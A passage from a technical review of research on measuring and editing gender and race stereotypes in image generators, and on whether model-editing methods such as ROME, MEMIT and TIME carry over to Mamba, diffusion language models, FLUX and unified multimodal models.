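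Wording alone can greatly change the share of women in the generated images. In an appendix, Orgad and colleagues report 76 percent women for "A painting of a designer" but 16 percent for "a designer laughing". For bakers, the figures were 36 percent in paintings and 76 percent "in the workplace". The researchers suggest that the training images may be biased differently in different contexts. The gap for designers is far too large to be chance, but the gap for bakers could be, since the researchers picked it from many possible comparisons.

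This difference between prompts is a problem for any edit that uses a single strength per job. An edit that balances a prompt starting at 76 percent women will make one starting at 16 percent less balanced. The score can also hide the difference, because Orgad and colleagues pool the five test prompts before calculating Δ. The two designer prompts average 46 percent women, which would count as nearly balanced even though neither is.

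### What 24 pictures can show

Each test prompt had only 24 pictures. A balanced generator would produce between 7 and 17 pictures of women in about 98 percent of such tests, so a measured share from 29 to 71 percent is compatible with an even split. Pooling five prompts gives about 120 pictures and a margin of roughly nine points either way, which is enough to show that CEOs were still mostly men after the edit and that the edit for teachers overshot.

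Random variation also keeps the average Δ above zero. For a balanced generator and an even number of pictures *n*, the expected value is

$$E[\Delta] = \frac{1}{2^n}\binom{n}{n/2} \approx \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi n}}$$

The formula gives 0.16 for 24 pictures, 0.13 for 40 and 0.05 for 250. Orgad and colleagues calculated Δ from eight random seeds at a time, or 40 pictures per job. For comparison, they also gave the unedited model prompts with a randomly chosen gender, such as "a female CEO" or "a male CEO". This scored 0.142, close to the 0.13 predicted for a fair coin, so TIME's 0.28 is closer to the best possible score than it looks.

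The same noise can mislead the search for λ, which aimed for a Δ below 0.1. If the search used 24 pictures to test each λ, it would need 11, 12 or 13 women to meet that target. A perfectly balanced edit would pass only 46 percent of the time, while an edit that really gave 35 percent women would pass 17 percent of the time, so a search that tries many values could easily stop at a poor one. This may explain some of the misses, but not the one for nurses, because a generator that drew 92 percent women would almost never pass.

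### When an edit reaches other jobs

Editing "physician" with TIME also made the gender mix of neurologists and surgeons more even. This looks like successful generalization, since neurologists and surgeons are physicians. The effect of the software developer edit on CEOs is harder to judge. Orgad and colleagues found that jobs with the same stereotypical gender tended to affect one another most. This would follow from TIME's formula if those jobs have similar text vectors, because an edit moves other words in proportion to their overlap with the edited one.

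The truth determines which neighbours should change after a factual edit, but after a stereotype edit it seems most sensible to look at where each neighbour started. If the goal is an even split, moving CEOs from 4 percent women towards half is an improvement, whatever caused it. The same shift would make supervisors less balanced, because they were already at 47 percent. Even helpful spillover makes edits hard to combine, because a CEO edit tuned on its own will overshoot if the developer edit has already raised the share of women among CEOs.

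When Orgad and colleagues edited all the jobs together, Δ fell only to 0.48. CEOs reached 33 percent women, but teachers fell to 25 percent and housekeepers stayed at 83 percent. Spillover could explain this, but so could the use of one λ for every job. Gandikota and colleagues measured a similar Δ of 0.44 for TIME when they compared it with UCE. They attributed it to interference between edited jobs, so their figure probably describes combined edits and shouldn't be compared with the 0.28 for separate ones.

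### Prompts that already state a gender

After an edit that makes "a nurse" produce more men, "a female nurse" should still produce women. TIME does well here. After edits towards men, "a female [profession]" still produced women 99.7 percent of the time, compared with 100 percent before. For edits towards women, Orgad and colleagues report a fall from 94 to 88.4 percent. They don't state the prompt, but the figures are presumably the share of men for "a male [profession]". If so, the share of pictures that didn't match the requested gender nearly doubled, from 6 to 11.6 percent.

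Some prompts imply a gender without naming it. After the physician edit, all the example pictures for "a pregnant doctor" showed women. The weight edit has an advantage here over a program that inserts "male" or "female" into prompts at random, which would sometimes produce "a pregnant male doctor". However, these are selected examples, and they don't show how the edit handles less obvious cues.

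### Added words and backgrounds

Words that have nothing to do with gender can bring a stereotype back. Gandikota and colleagues found that "person" produced men in 50 percent of 100 pictures, while "successful person" produced men in 88 percent. Balancing a list of jobs doesn't directly change what "successful" adds to a prompt. Words for race also shift the gender balance, which differed between "a black person" and "a native american person". An edit that balanced gender on average for "a doctor" could leave both effects in place.

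Park and colleagues tested backgrounds more systematically. For each of 36 jobs, they asked a language model for a suitable place, such as a hospital for nurses or a supermarket for cashiers, and added that place to the prompt. The table shows the imbalance in Stable Diffusion 1.5 without and with a background. The last column covers combinations such as Asian women.

| Method | Gender | Race | Gender and race |
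|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.71 → 0.71 | 0.60 → 0.55 | 0.56 → 0.50 |
| UCE | 0.34 → 0.49 | 0.27 → 0.41 | 0.16 → 0.32 |
| Fine-tuned text encoder | 0.48 → 0.56 | 0.29 → 0.37 | 0.24 → 0.28 |
| Entanglement-free attention | 0.06 → 0.06 | 0.04 → 0.06 | 0.03 → 0.05 |

Adding backgrounds to the prompts didn't make the unedited model more biased, so UCE's worse scores mean that the edit had less effect. UCE kept about 60 percent of its improvement for gender and only 40 to 45 percent for race and for the combinations. This is the clearest evidence that a closed-form stereotype edit weakens on slightly longer prompts, even with quite ordinary backgrounds. Entanglement-free attention weakened much less, probably because it picks a group at random for every picture and adjusts its strength to the image.

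### Hats, scarves and briefcases

Adding clothes or accessories to a prompt can also change the gender imbalance in the pictures. Li, Chang and Chen (2025), in *How Bias Binds*, added them to job prompts for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and generated 200 pictures per job. A scarf raised the imbalance for assistants from below 0.6 to above 0.9, while a briefcase reduced it for jobs that leaned female, such as secretary. The colour of a hat also made a difference. Black hats increased the imbalance for designers, and green hats increased it for assistants but reduced it for farmers and guards.

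They also tested three existing methods that reduce bias without retraining the model, and concluded that adding clothes to the prompt makes these methods fail. Some individual jobs support this better than the averages do. For a method called SelfDisc, when the prompts mentioned clothes, the imbalance rose from 0.09 to 0.42 for mechanics and from 0.38 to 0.76 for secretaries. But the average across all jobs was 0.62 without clothes in the prompt and 0.61 with them, so the method was already doing badly on plain job titles.

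Another method, FairQueue, had an average imbalance of only 0.04 on the prompts with clothes, but many of its pictures no longer showed recognisable signs of the job, and its doctors looked much like its assistants. This would be a near-perfect result if judged only by the number of men and women, so Li and colleagues combine the gender score with a measure of how well the picture matches the prompt.

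### Longer and more natural prompts

Most tests use new prompts that are close to the old ones. *Training-Free Debiasing of Diffusion Models via CLIP-Guided Denoising Optimization* (2026) reports better fairness scores on an "unseen" prompt, but that prompt is "a photo of a {profession}". *LightFair* includes 16 prompts from real users, with subjects such as tigers, sunflowers and Taylor Swift. The pictures before and after editing were almost identical. This suggests that the edit has few side effects, but it doesn't test whether the edit balances gender when the prompt leaves it open.

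A harder test comes from Plitsis, Bouritsas and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search*. Their program searches for natural-sounding prompts that mention no gender or race but still push the pictures towards one group. A language model proposes the prompt one token at a time, and the program keeps the candidates with the highest scores on

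$$\log P(s) + \lambda \log\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} P(a \mid s, \text{noise}_i)\right)$$

Here *s* is the prompt and *a* is a group, such as men. The first term is high for fluent text. The second is high if a classifier predicts that group from the generator's internal activations across *K* random starts. The weight λ sets how much the search favours biased prompts over fluent ones.

They tested Stable Diffusion 1.5 and a version with a text encoder that Shen and colleagues had fine-tuned to reduce bias. Park and colleagues tested the same fine-tuning method with backgrounds. For each kind of prompt, they started with 100 prompts, removed those that revealed the group, and generated ten pictures for each remaining prompt.

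| Prompts | Men, unedited, % | Men, fine-tuned, % | White people, unedited, % | White people, fine-tuned, % |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Fixed job template | 53 | 49 | 77 | 28 |
| Written by a language model | 69 | 59 | 76 | 48 |
| Same, told to favour the group subtly | 85 | 73 | 76 | 54 |
| Found by the search | 91 | 76 | 82 | 40 |

The second row is the most relevant to ordinary use. On the template, the fine-tuned model came close to an even split of 25 percent for each of the four racial groups. On prompts written freely by a language model, the share of White people rose to 48 percent and the share of Black people fell from 23 to 13 percent. The increase in men is harder to interpret, because the language model may have chosen more jobs that lean male. The fine-tuned model was still less biased than the original on these prompts, so its training partly carried over.

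The searched prompts show how far someone can push the model, not what typical users will see. For race, they were worse than the ordinary prompts at getting the fine-tuned model to produce White people. The researchers also missed at least one prompt when removing revealing ones, since one printed example refers to a doctor's patient as "her patient". Neither the fine-tuned model nor a second model in the study, which the researchers adjusted during generation, used a closed-form edit, so the results for TIME and UCE could be better or worse.

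The search also finds phrases that few people would think to test. In unedited Stable Diffusion 1.5, adding "with intense focus" to "scientist" raised the share of men from 65 to 95 percent. "Artist" gave 58 percent men on its own, 79 percent with "focusing intently" and 16 percent with "ethereally beautiful". The search also worked on prompts that described a person in some situation without naming a job, reaching 80 percent men when searching toward men and 69 percent women when searching toward women.

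*A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2025) offers a less adversarial way to cover such cases. Its 3,217 prompts include places, objects, 575 occupations and 1,405 everyday activities, and a language model wrote several phrasings. Testing TIME or UCE on a set like this would show much more about everyday use than testing them on another list of job titles.

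### Objects the prompt doesn't mention

The association also runs the other way, from the person's gender to the surroundings. In *Stable Diffusion Exposed*, Wu, Nakashima and Garcia (2023) took ordinary captions about "a person" and made two more versions of each, with "a woman" and "a man". They generated images for all three versions from the same random noise in Stable Diffusion 1.4, 2.0 and 2.1, then used an object detector to list the objects in each image.

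Objects named in the caption mostly appeared equally often for women and men, but objects that the model added by itself did not. On one set of captions, families, children, salads and meals appeared more often with women, and baseball teams and golfers with men. The statistical tests are a poor guide to the size of these differences, because even tiny gaps would be significant in the sets with tens of thousands of pictures. The detector also missed many things that people could see, although it rarely reported something that wasn't there.

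In Stable Diffusion 1.4, the pictures for "a person" were closer to those for "a man" than to those for "a woman", with average CLIP similarities of 0.808 and 0.794. The text vectors showed the same pattern, at 0.931 and 0.909, so Wu and colleagues concluded that the bias originates in the text encoder. The gaps are small, and a correlation between the two stages can't rule out a further contribution from the denoiser. But the pattern held for all three models and every set of captions, as well as for a single caption with 1,000 different seeds.

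These results matter for editing because TIME takes its targets from phrases such as "a female CEO", and UCE adds the vectors for words such as "female" to the vector for the job. The edits may therefore also add clothes and surroundings that the model links with "female". An edited model could draw equal numbers of male and female CEOs but put the men in boardrooms and the women in kitchens, which you couldn't detect by counting faces.

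### Who does the counting

Most of these gender scores come from CLIP, which has stereotypes of its own. If CLIP mistook a tenth of the women in hard hats for men and made no errors in the other direction, a set of pictures that it scored as half women would contain about 56 percent women. TIME's and UCE's tests would both miss this error, because CLIP set the strength of each edit as well as scoring the results.

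CLIP also affects which jobs get tested. Orgad and colleagues dropped "mover" because CLIP couldn't classify the people in the pictures, and "editor" and "accountant" because the diffusion model's pictures for them didn't show people. They also changed the expected stereotype where the model's pictures didn't match US labour statistics, as with tailors. These choices are reasonable, but they make the list less representative of the jobs people might ask for.

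The measurements for race are even weaker. Gandikota and colleagues judged race by eye, and Park and colleagues had CLIP choose among "White", "Black", "Asian" and "Indian". The gender scores allow only two answers, so they can't show how an edit affects the portrayal of non-binary people. Several of the researchers acknowledge this, and Orgad and colleagues add that trying to edit in a "non-binary" appearance could create new stereotypes.

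Human judges can at least check the classifier. In *Inference Time Debiasing Concepts in Diffusion Models*, Kupssinskü, Bochernitsan and colleagues (2025) had two people inspect 1,200 pictures of nurses, firefighters and CEOs for gender, ethnicity and age. People can also misjudge gender or ethnicity, but their mistakes don't come from the model that set the strength of the edit.

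## Whether edits carry over to other kinds of model

Nearly all the editing methods so far were built for GPT-style language models or for image generators with a U-Net. Someone adapting one to a different kind of model could try to reuse the weight change itself, the location of the edit, or the editing procedure.

The weight change is a grid of numbers to add to one particular matrix. It might still work in a further-trained copy of the same model, but it can't be added to a matrix of a different shape. Adding it to a matrix of the same shape in an unrelated model wouldn't make the intended edit, because that model represents concepts with different directions.

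An edit's location is the kind of layer and token it targets, such as an early-to-middle feed-forward layer at the subject's last token. Its recipe is the procedure for computing the change to the weights. ROME, for example, searches for a value and then uses it in a formula. A recipe can work in a new model even if the best layer to edit is different, as it was between the versions of Stable Diffusion that LocoGen searched.

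### Mamba, a model without attention

Mamba is a language model that reads from left to right, as GPT does, but has neither attention nor feed-forward layers. At each token, a Mamba block adds

$$o_i = W_o\,(s_i \otimes g_i)$$

to the running vector. The vector $s_i$ carries information from earlier tokens, and the gate $g_i$ depends only on the current one. The symbol ⊗ means that the model multiplies the two lists number by number. Two more matrices, $W_a$ and $W_g$, prepare the inputs for $s_i$ and $g_i$.

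ROME edits the second matrix of a feed-forward layer. Mamba has no separate feed-forward layers, so Sen Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, had to find a different matrix to edit. They traced 400 facts in Mamba-2.8b, swapping the subject for another (Pelé for Michael Jordan) instead of adding noise. As in GPT models, the answer came back when they restored the running vector at the subject's last token in the early and middle layers, or at the prompt's last token in later layers.

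The vector $s_i$ had a strong effect only at the end of the prompt, much like attention. No part of the block behaved like a feed-forward layer, which has a strong effect at the subject and little effect at the end. The gate came closest, but its effects were very weak. When the researchers blocked each path in turn, $W_o$ mattered most at both the subject and the end of the prompt.

They then tried ROME on all three matrices at every layer, using 2,000 edits from CounterFact. Each matrix gave high scores over a range of early and middle layers, but edits to $W_g$ failed abruptly at some middle layers, and early edits to $W_a$ didn't generalize well to reworded prompts. $W_o$ worked best overall. Its edits had good generalization and specificity over a range of layers, as did edits to Pythia-2.8b, a transformer of the same size.

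The editing method and the rough location both carried over to Mamba, but the researchers had to find the right matrix by trial and error. Everything a block contributes passes through $W_o$, so that matrix is an obvious place to intervene regardless of where the facts are stored. The result therefore doesn't show that Mamba stores its facts in $W_o$.

In a transformer, researchers can block one token's attention to another, but this tool didn't carry over to Mamba. Mamba mixes each token with its neighbours before a nonlinear step, so information gets around any such block. Sen Sharma and colleagues could only cut a token off from all later tokens at once, which is a much cruder test.

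They speculate that the familiar location, the end of the subject's name, results from reading left to right. A model that reads this way can first recognise the whole subject there, so it makes sense for it to look up the facts at that point.

### Models that fill in masked tokens

Masked diffusion language models allow a test of this idea. They start with a fully masked answer and fill it in over several steps, using the text on both sides of each gap. Every token can attend to the whole name, so the model doesn't have to reach the end of the name before using all of it.

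Park and Jo compared two diffusion language models with autoregressive models of the same size and depth. They paired LLaDA with Llama 3, and Dream with Qwen2.5, whose weights Dream started from. In all four models, causal tracing pointed to the early-to-middle feed-forward layers at the subject's last token. Dream may have inherited this pattern from Qwen2.5, but LLaDA was trained from scratch, so it must have developed the pattern during its own training.

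The peaks were lower in the masked models, though. Among facts that both models in a pair recalled with similar confidence, LLaDA's peak was 18 to 57 percent as high as Llama's, and Dream's was 41 to 72 percent as high as Qwen's. Left-to-right reading can't fully explain the location, but it may make recall more concentrated there.

To use MEMIT in these models, the researchers put one masked token after the prompt for each token of the new answer. They then search for a value that makes the model predict all the answer tokens together. They also read the key with the masks in place, because later tokens affect the vectors of earlier ones in these models.

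The best four layers to edit were 1 to 4 in Llama 3, 4 to 7 in LLaDA, 7 to 10 in Qwen and 4 to 7 in Dream. The best layers differed even between Dream and Qwen, the model Dream came from, but this may not mean much, since edits to Dream worked well over a wide range of layers.

After 500 CounterFact edits made in one batch, LLaDA wrote the new answer 91 percent of the time and Dream 97 percent, compared with 99 percent for Llama 3 and 100 percent for Qwen. Nearly all those answers were a single token long. The results were very different for longer answers, which came from another set of facts. The table shows how often each model wrote the whole new answer.

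| Tokens in answer | Llama 3, % | LLaDA, % | LLaDA, corrected, % | Qwen2.5, % | Dream, % | Dream, corrected, % |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 98 | 92 | – | 100 | 97 | – |
| 2 | 95 | 60 | 87 | 99 | 88 | 99 |
| 3 | 92 | 33 | 76 | 97 | 47 | 90 |
| 4 | 89 | 27 | 73 | 95 | 34 | 80 |

The problem was that the search used only fully masked answers, but once these models have filled in one token, they have to complete a partly filled answer. Park and Jo checked this with edits for which LLaDA predicted every token correctly from the masks. When they revealed the first correct token, at least one of the remaining predictions became wrong in 33 to 53 percent of cases, depending on the answer's length. For example, an edit meant to produce "trance" produced "dance".

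The correction reveals a random selection of the answer's tokens at each step of the search. It also uses more steps, but these account for only part of the gain. With the same number of steps but no revealed tokens, LLaDA reached 39 percent on four-token answers, compared with 73 percent with the full correction. Even with the correction, LLaDA gave the new four-token answer to only 36 percent of reworded prompts, and Dream to 60 percent.

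The correction also helped other editing methods. On four-token answers, it raised AlphaEdit's success rate from 34 to 91 percent in LLaDA and from 46 to 84 percent in Dream. PMET improved less, reaching 67 percent in LLaDA and 61 percent in Dream.

The location of the associations thus carried over more easily than the editing method. For stereotypes, an edit that balances "he" and "she" should avoid the problem with long answers, because each pronoun is normally one token. However, these experiments tested only facts, not stereotypes.

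### Why TIME and UCE don't fit joint attention

TIME and UCE need a fixed text vector for "CEO", which they map to a new key and value. With joint attention, only the first block receives text vectors that the image hasn't yet affected, so later blocks have no single input to put into the editing formula. An editor could average the vectors over many pictures, but the edit would then fit each picture less well. FLUX's single-stream blocks also have no separate text matrices to edit.

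Chen and colleagues' steering method, FAIRFLOW, changes no weights, so it can't show whether a weight edit would carry over to other kinds of model. But the researchers first looked for the layers that control gender and race, so their work is relevant to locating learned associations.

### Tracing gender and race in FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3

They ran the model on two prompts that named the same occupation but differed in gender or race, using the same random seed. They then copied one layer's output for the image tokens from the second run into the first, only during the early part of generation. The layer's score is

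$$C(l) = 1 - \text{LPIPS}\big(x_l,\ x_{\text{target}}\big)$$

where $x_l$ is the altered picture, $x_{\text{target}}$ is the picture from the second prompt, and LPIPS measures how different two pictures look. A high score means that swapping one layer made the first picture resemble the second.

The highest-scoring layers were 2, 18, 26 and 54 of the 57 in FLUX.1-dev, and 0, 1, 3, 19, 21 and 22 of the 24 in Stable Diffusion 3. Chen and colleagues measured attention in these layers and inferred a similar sequence in both models, in which early layers lay out the picture, a later one takes in the word for gender or race, and late layers spread the result across the image.

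The word had its strongest effect at layer 18 in FLUX, about a third of the way through, but at layer 3 in Stable Diffusion 3. So even if the sequence is the same, finding the layers would require tracing each new model. FLUX's layer 26 doesn't fit the sequence well because its attention was weak. The researchers guess that feed-forward layers do the processing around there.

These traces call for caution for two reasons. LPIPS compares whole images, so a layer that controls pose or layout could score well even if it has little to do with gender. The prompts also specified gender or race, whereas a stereotype appears when the prompt doesn't. Chen and colleagues used prompts that left these unspecified and found that the image tokens influenced the text tokens, which is more direct evidence about stereotypes.

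### Steering the traced layers

For each gender or race, FAIRFLOW learns one vector $c_l$ at each chosen layer. Training runs the model on a source prompt, on a target prompt, and on the source prompt with the vectors added. It then adjusts the vectors to bring the run with added vectors close to the target run, both at the chosen layers and in the model's final prediction. A small penalty keeps the vectors short so that they don't pick up differences in lighting or background.

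During generation, the method changes an image token's vector $h_l$ to

$$\tilde h_l = \frac{\|h_l\|}{\|h_l + \alpha c_l\|}\,(h_l + \alpha c_l)$$

where α sets the strength and the fraction restores the vector's original length. The operator controls the mix of people by choosing how often to apply each group's vectors.

The researchers used 30 occupations to find the layers and learn the vectors, then tested the method on 100 others, using six pictures for each. The table shows how balanced the groups were, on a scale where 1 means equal shares and 0 means only one group appears. The last column of scores for each model covers combinations of gender and race.

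| Method | FLUX.1-dev: gender | Race | Both | Stable Diffusion 3: gender | Race | Both |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 0.084 | 0.164 | 0.135 | 0.113 | 0.176 | 0.156 |
| Fair Diffusion | 0.244 | 0.464 | 0.323 | 0.648 | 0.468 | 0.452 |
| Weak Guidance | 0.486 | 0.254 | 0.286 | 0.300 | 0.174 | 0.508 |
| FairImagen | 0.236 | 0.224 | 0.210 | 0.173 | 0.218 | 0.174 |
| BiasNeuron | 0.276 | 0.245 | 0.222 | 0.128 | 0.160 | 0.124 |
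| FAIRFLOW | 0.600 | 0.489 | 0.556 | 0.597 | 0.656 | 0.494 |

FAIRFLOW scored best on FLUX. On Stable Diffusion 3, Fair Diffusion did slightly better for gender, but its image quality score fell from 0.749 to 0.484, while FAIRFLOW's fell only to 0.739.

FAIRFLOW's gender scores may be better than they look. The very low scores for the unedited models suggest that each reported score is an average of separate scores for each occupation. In that case, a generator equally likely to draw a man or a woman would score only about 0.69, because six random pictures often don't split evenly between men and women.

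BiasNeuron, which finds neurons linked to bias and updates them, is the only method in the table that changes weights. It helped a little on FLUX, but on Stable Diffusion 3 it barely changed the gender score and slightly worsened the other two. This is a discouraging result for weight edits in these models, but it comes from only one method, tested by the developers of a competing one.

The choice of layers mattered. Steering random layers of Stable Diffusion 3 gave 0.430 for gender and 0.506 for race, compared with 0.597 and 0.656 for the traced layers. Still, random layers achieved about two-thirds of the improvement. If the researchers drew six layers at random from all 24, one or two would typically have been traced layers, which may explain part of the random layers' improvement.

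How the vectors were made mattered even more. Using the plain difference between the two runs instead of a trained vector gave a gender balance of 0.090, no better than without steering. EquiSteer's steering vectors for cross-attention came from such differences, so that method may not carry over to joint attention, or it might have needed a different strength.

In a harder test, the researchers used 50 prompts describing complex scenes, written by the language model Gemini 3. FAIRFLOW still made the groups more balanced, and it kept the pictures closer to the prompts than Fair Diffusion did, although Fair Diffusion improved the balance more in some cases. The researchers show these results only in a plot, so it is hard to tell how much of the effect remained. It would be useful to test FAIRFLOW on the backgrounds that weakened UCE and compare the two.

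### When the recipe needs a U-Net

A steering method can depend closely on the model's architecture. *RespoDiff* (Sreelatha, Nag and colleagues, 2025), for example, adds learned shifts at the bottleneck, the narrowest part of the U-Net. It trains one shift to make the model's predictions for "a person" match its predictions for, say, "a woman", and another to keep the rest of the picture close to the original.

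Although trained only on "a person", the shifts also worked for 36 professions. The average gender imbalance, where 0 is an even split, fell from 0.68 to 0.14 in Stable Diffusion 1.4 and from 0.72 to 0.26 in SD-XL. The method therefore carried over to a larger U-Net, though it reduced the imbalance less there.

FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3 have no U-Net, so they lack this bottleneck. Adapting the method to them would require applying the shifts elsewhere, perhaps in the layers that FAIRFLOW located by tracing.

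### Changing the text vector in FLUX

Chen and colleagues argue that changing only the text can miss bias that forms as text and image interact. The low scores for FairImagen, which tries to make the text vectors neutral, seem to support this argument. But another method that changes only the text did very well on FLUX.

FLUX.1-dev reads each prompt with two encoders. T5 supplies a vector for every token, while CLIP supplies one vector that summarises the whole prompt. Sambandham and Schön (2026), in *Embedding Arithmetic*, change only the CLIP summary. They take the difference between the vectors for prompts with and without a word such as "female", average it over ten professions, and scale the result to length 1. During generation, they pick an attribute at random and compute

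$$e_{\text{target}} = e_{\text{base}} + \alpha v_A$$

where $e_{\text{base}}$ is the vector for the user's prompt and $v_A$ is the averaged direction. They used the same strength, α = 1.25, for every job. There are 14 directions, covering gender, race and their combinations.

They generated 100 pictures for each of four professions they hadn't used to find the directions, and measured gender balance by entropy. Entropy can make a lopsided mix look fairly balanced, since a score of 0.68 out of 1 means the rarer gender appears in only 18 percent of pictures. The table therefore converts their scores into the rarer gender's approximate share.

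| Profession | FLUX, unchanged, % | Gender directions, % | Combined directions, % | SD 3.5, unchanged, % | Gender directions, % | Combined directions, % |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Firefighter | 11 | 50 | 44 | 1 | 44 | 44 |
| Mechanic | 1 | 50 | 44 | 0 | 44 | 44 |
| Flight attendant | 8 | 44 | 44 | 0 | 8 | 12 |
| Nurse | 0 | 37 | 18 | 0 | 25 | 28 |

The combined directions also made race far more varied. On FLUX, race entropy for mechanics rose from 0.08 to 0.93. In most cases, other models that answered questions about the pictures were about as likely as before to recognise the intended profession.

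The weaker results for nurses show the same difficulty that TIME had with using a single strength. In a separate test, a carpenter became a woman at a strength of about 0.75, but a nurse became a man only at about 1.5. A strength of 1.25 is therefore not quite enough for the nurse, though it is more than enough for the carpenter.

These results don't directly contradict FAIRFLOW's, because the tests used different prompts, professions and measures. The text-side methods probably differ in their results because FairImagen removes information about gender, so the rest of the model can still default to its usual gender, while Embedding Arithmetic adds a specific one. Weak Guidance also adds an attribute, and it had the best gender score of the text-side methods that Chen and colleagues tried on FLUX.

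The summary vector affects the whole picture, which limits the method when a picture shows several people. Sambandham and Schön warn that the people in "a team of doctors" might all come out with the same gender or race. The method also can't reliably give two people in one scene different attributes.

Embedding Arithmetic also suggests one case in which a weight change itself might carry over. Stable Diffusion 1.4 and FLUX.1-dev use the same CLIP text encoder, so someone could copy an edited encoder from one to the other. In FLUX, the T5 encoder would still supply an unedited encoding of the prompt, but the paper's results show that changing CLIP's summary of the prompt can be enough to change the gender of the person in the image. The copied edit would still need testing in FLUX, which uses much less of CLIP's output than Stable Diffusion does.

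### When a text edit should change the picture

Unified multimodal models generate both text and images. In many of them, a language model processes the prompt and passes the resulting vectors to a diffusion transformer, which generates the image. If someone edits the language model to describe apples as blue, will the images also show blue apples?

*Do Text Edits Generalize to Visual Generation?* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces UniKE, a test of whether text edits carry over to image generation. Of its 2,971 edits, 964 change a visible attribute, such as colour or shape, and 2,007 change a relation, such as a person's occupation. The image prompts never mention the new answer. Another model judges whether each picture shows the edited fact.

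The edits used MEMIT, PMET and AlphaEdit in the middle feed-forward layers of three models. AlphaEdit had to be adjusted for two of the models because its usual projection restricted the changes too much and made their output worse.

In text, the success rate reached 92 percent for relation edits made to OmniGen2 with AlphaEdit. Across all edits, the best success rate was 78 percent in text but 18.5 percent in images. The table gives the overall results for PMET.

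| Model | New answer in text, % | New fact in picture, % | Model states the fact when asked to reason, % | New fact in picture after reasoning, % |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ovis-U1 | 72.2 | 9.7 | 53.6 | 28.3 |
| BLIP3o-4B | 76.3 | 18.5 | 53.2 | 19.3 |
| OmniGen2 | 76.2 | 11.4 | 52.0 | 16.0 |

The text scores are generous because an edit counts as successful if just the first token of the new answer is the model's top prediction. Success also depended on the prompt's wording. For attribute edits, it fell by roughly 70 percent when the prompt placed the object in a realistic scene instead of asking about it directly. Some of the gap between text and image results therefore comes from the familiar failure of edits to generalize, which is not specific to images.

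The rest seems to come from the link between the language model and the image generator. For 100 edits, Gao and colleagues measured how much the language model's output changed for the same neutral image prompt:

$$\Delta_{\cos}(a,b) = 1 - \frac{a^\top b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

The average change per token was 0.003 in Ovis-U1, 0.038 in OmniGen2 and 0.139 in BLIP3o-4B, where 0 means that two vectors point the same way. In Ovis-U1, the signal then passes through a fixed matrix that shrinks the vectors and can filter out part of the edit. The other two models have no such matrix, but most of their edits still didn't show in the pictures.

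An edit can change the language model's next word but have little effect on the image generator. The generator learned to produce images from the language model's ordinary vectors, and an edit may push those vectors in a direction that the generator never learned to interpret as "blue". This would fit the earlier evidence that edited facts take unusual paths through a language model.

Gao and colleagues therefore prompted the edited model for the relevant fact before generating the picture, and added its answer to the image prompt, so that "blue" reached the generator as an ordinary word. This raised the success rate for pictures by 18.6 percentage points in Ovis-U1, 4.6 in OmniGen2 and 0.8 in BLIP3o-4B. The change in the generator's average input grew by factors of 8.6, 5.1 and 2.1, respectively. Any added text would change that input, so the larger change alone doesn't show that the edited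 fact reached the generator, but since the pictures improved, at least some of it must have.

Facts with a clear visual sign were easiest to transfer. Among the relations, occupations transferred best, probably because uniforms and tools are easy to draw. Changes of shape transferred poorly, even when the model could produce them in text.

### Stereotypes in unified models

UniKE includes no stereotype edits, so it can't show whether balancing "he" and "she" in a model's text would also balance men and women in its pictures of CEOs. *On Fairness of Unified Multimodal Large Language Model for Image Generation* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studies stereotypes in these models, but uses training instead of a closed-form edit.

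The models showed little bias when they interpreted pictures but a lot when they generated them. Janus-Pro had a gender bias of 0.90, compared with 0.67 for Stable Diffusion. A developer who tested only a model's answers could easily miss the bias in the pictures it generates.

To find the source, they examined VILA-U, in which a language model produces image tokens and a separate decoder turns them into a picture. The decoder reliably drew the group a prompt asked for, so it was probably not the cause. They then compared the image tokens for neutral prompts, such as "a photo of a firefighter", with those for prompts that stated a gender. The neutral tokens were closest to those for the gender the model usually drew, so the choice of gender must already be present in the tokens.

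Liu and colleagues conclude that the bias comes mainly from the language model. That is fair for VILA-U, but its language model also does most of the image composition. The result doesn't show that the stereotype is stored in the same weights as the model's knowledge of words, or that an edit to its text would remove the stereotype.

For the remedy, they used FLUX.1-dev to make pictures of each occupation with every group stated in the prompt, then paired the pictures with neutral prompts. They first trained VILA-U on these pairs, then trained it further with the loss

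$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{bal}} = \log\left[1 + \left(\sigma\big(\log \text{OR}(y_1, y_2)\big) - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2\right]$$

OR is the ratio of the model's odds of producing a picture of one group, $y_1$, to its odds of producing a picture of another, $y_2$. The function σ turns the logarithm of this ratio into a number between 0 and 1. When the odds are equal, that number is one half and the loss is zero. The training cut VILA-U's gender bias by about 72 percent.

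Unlike TIME and UCE, this recipe doesn't need a token whose vector stays fixed, something models with joint attention lack. But it trains the model directly on balanced images, so its success isn't evidence that editing through text alone would change the images the model generates.
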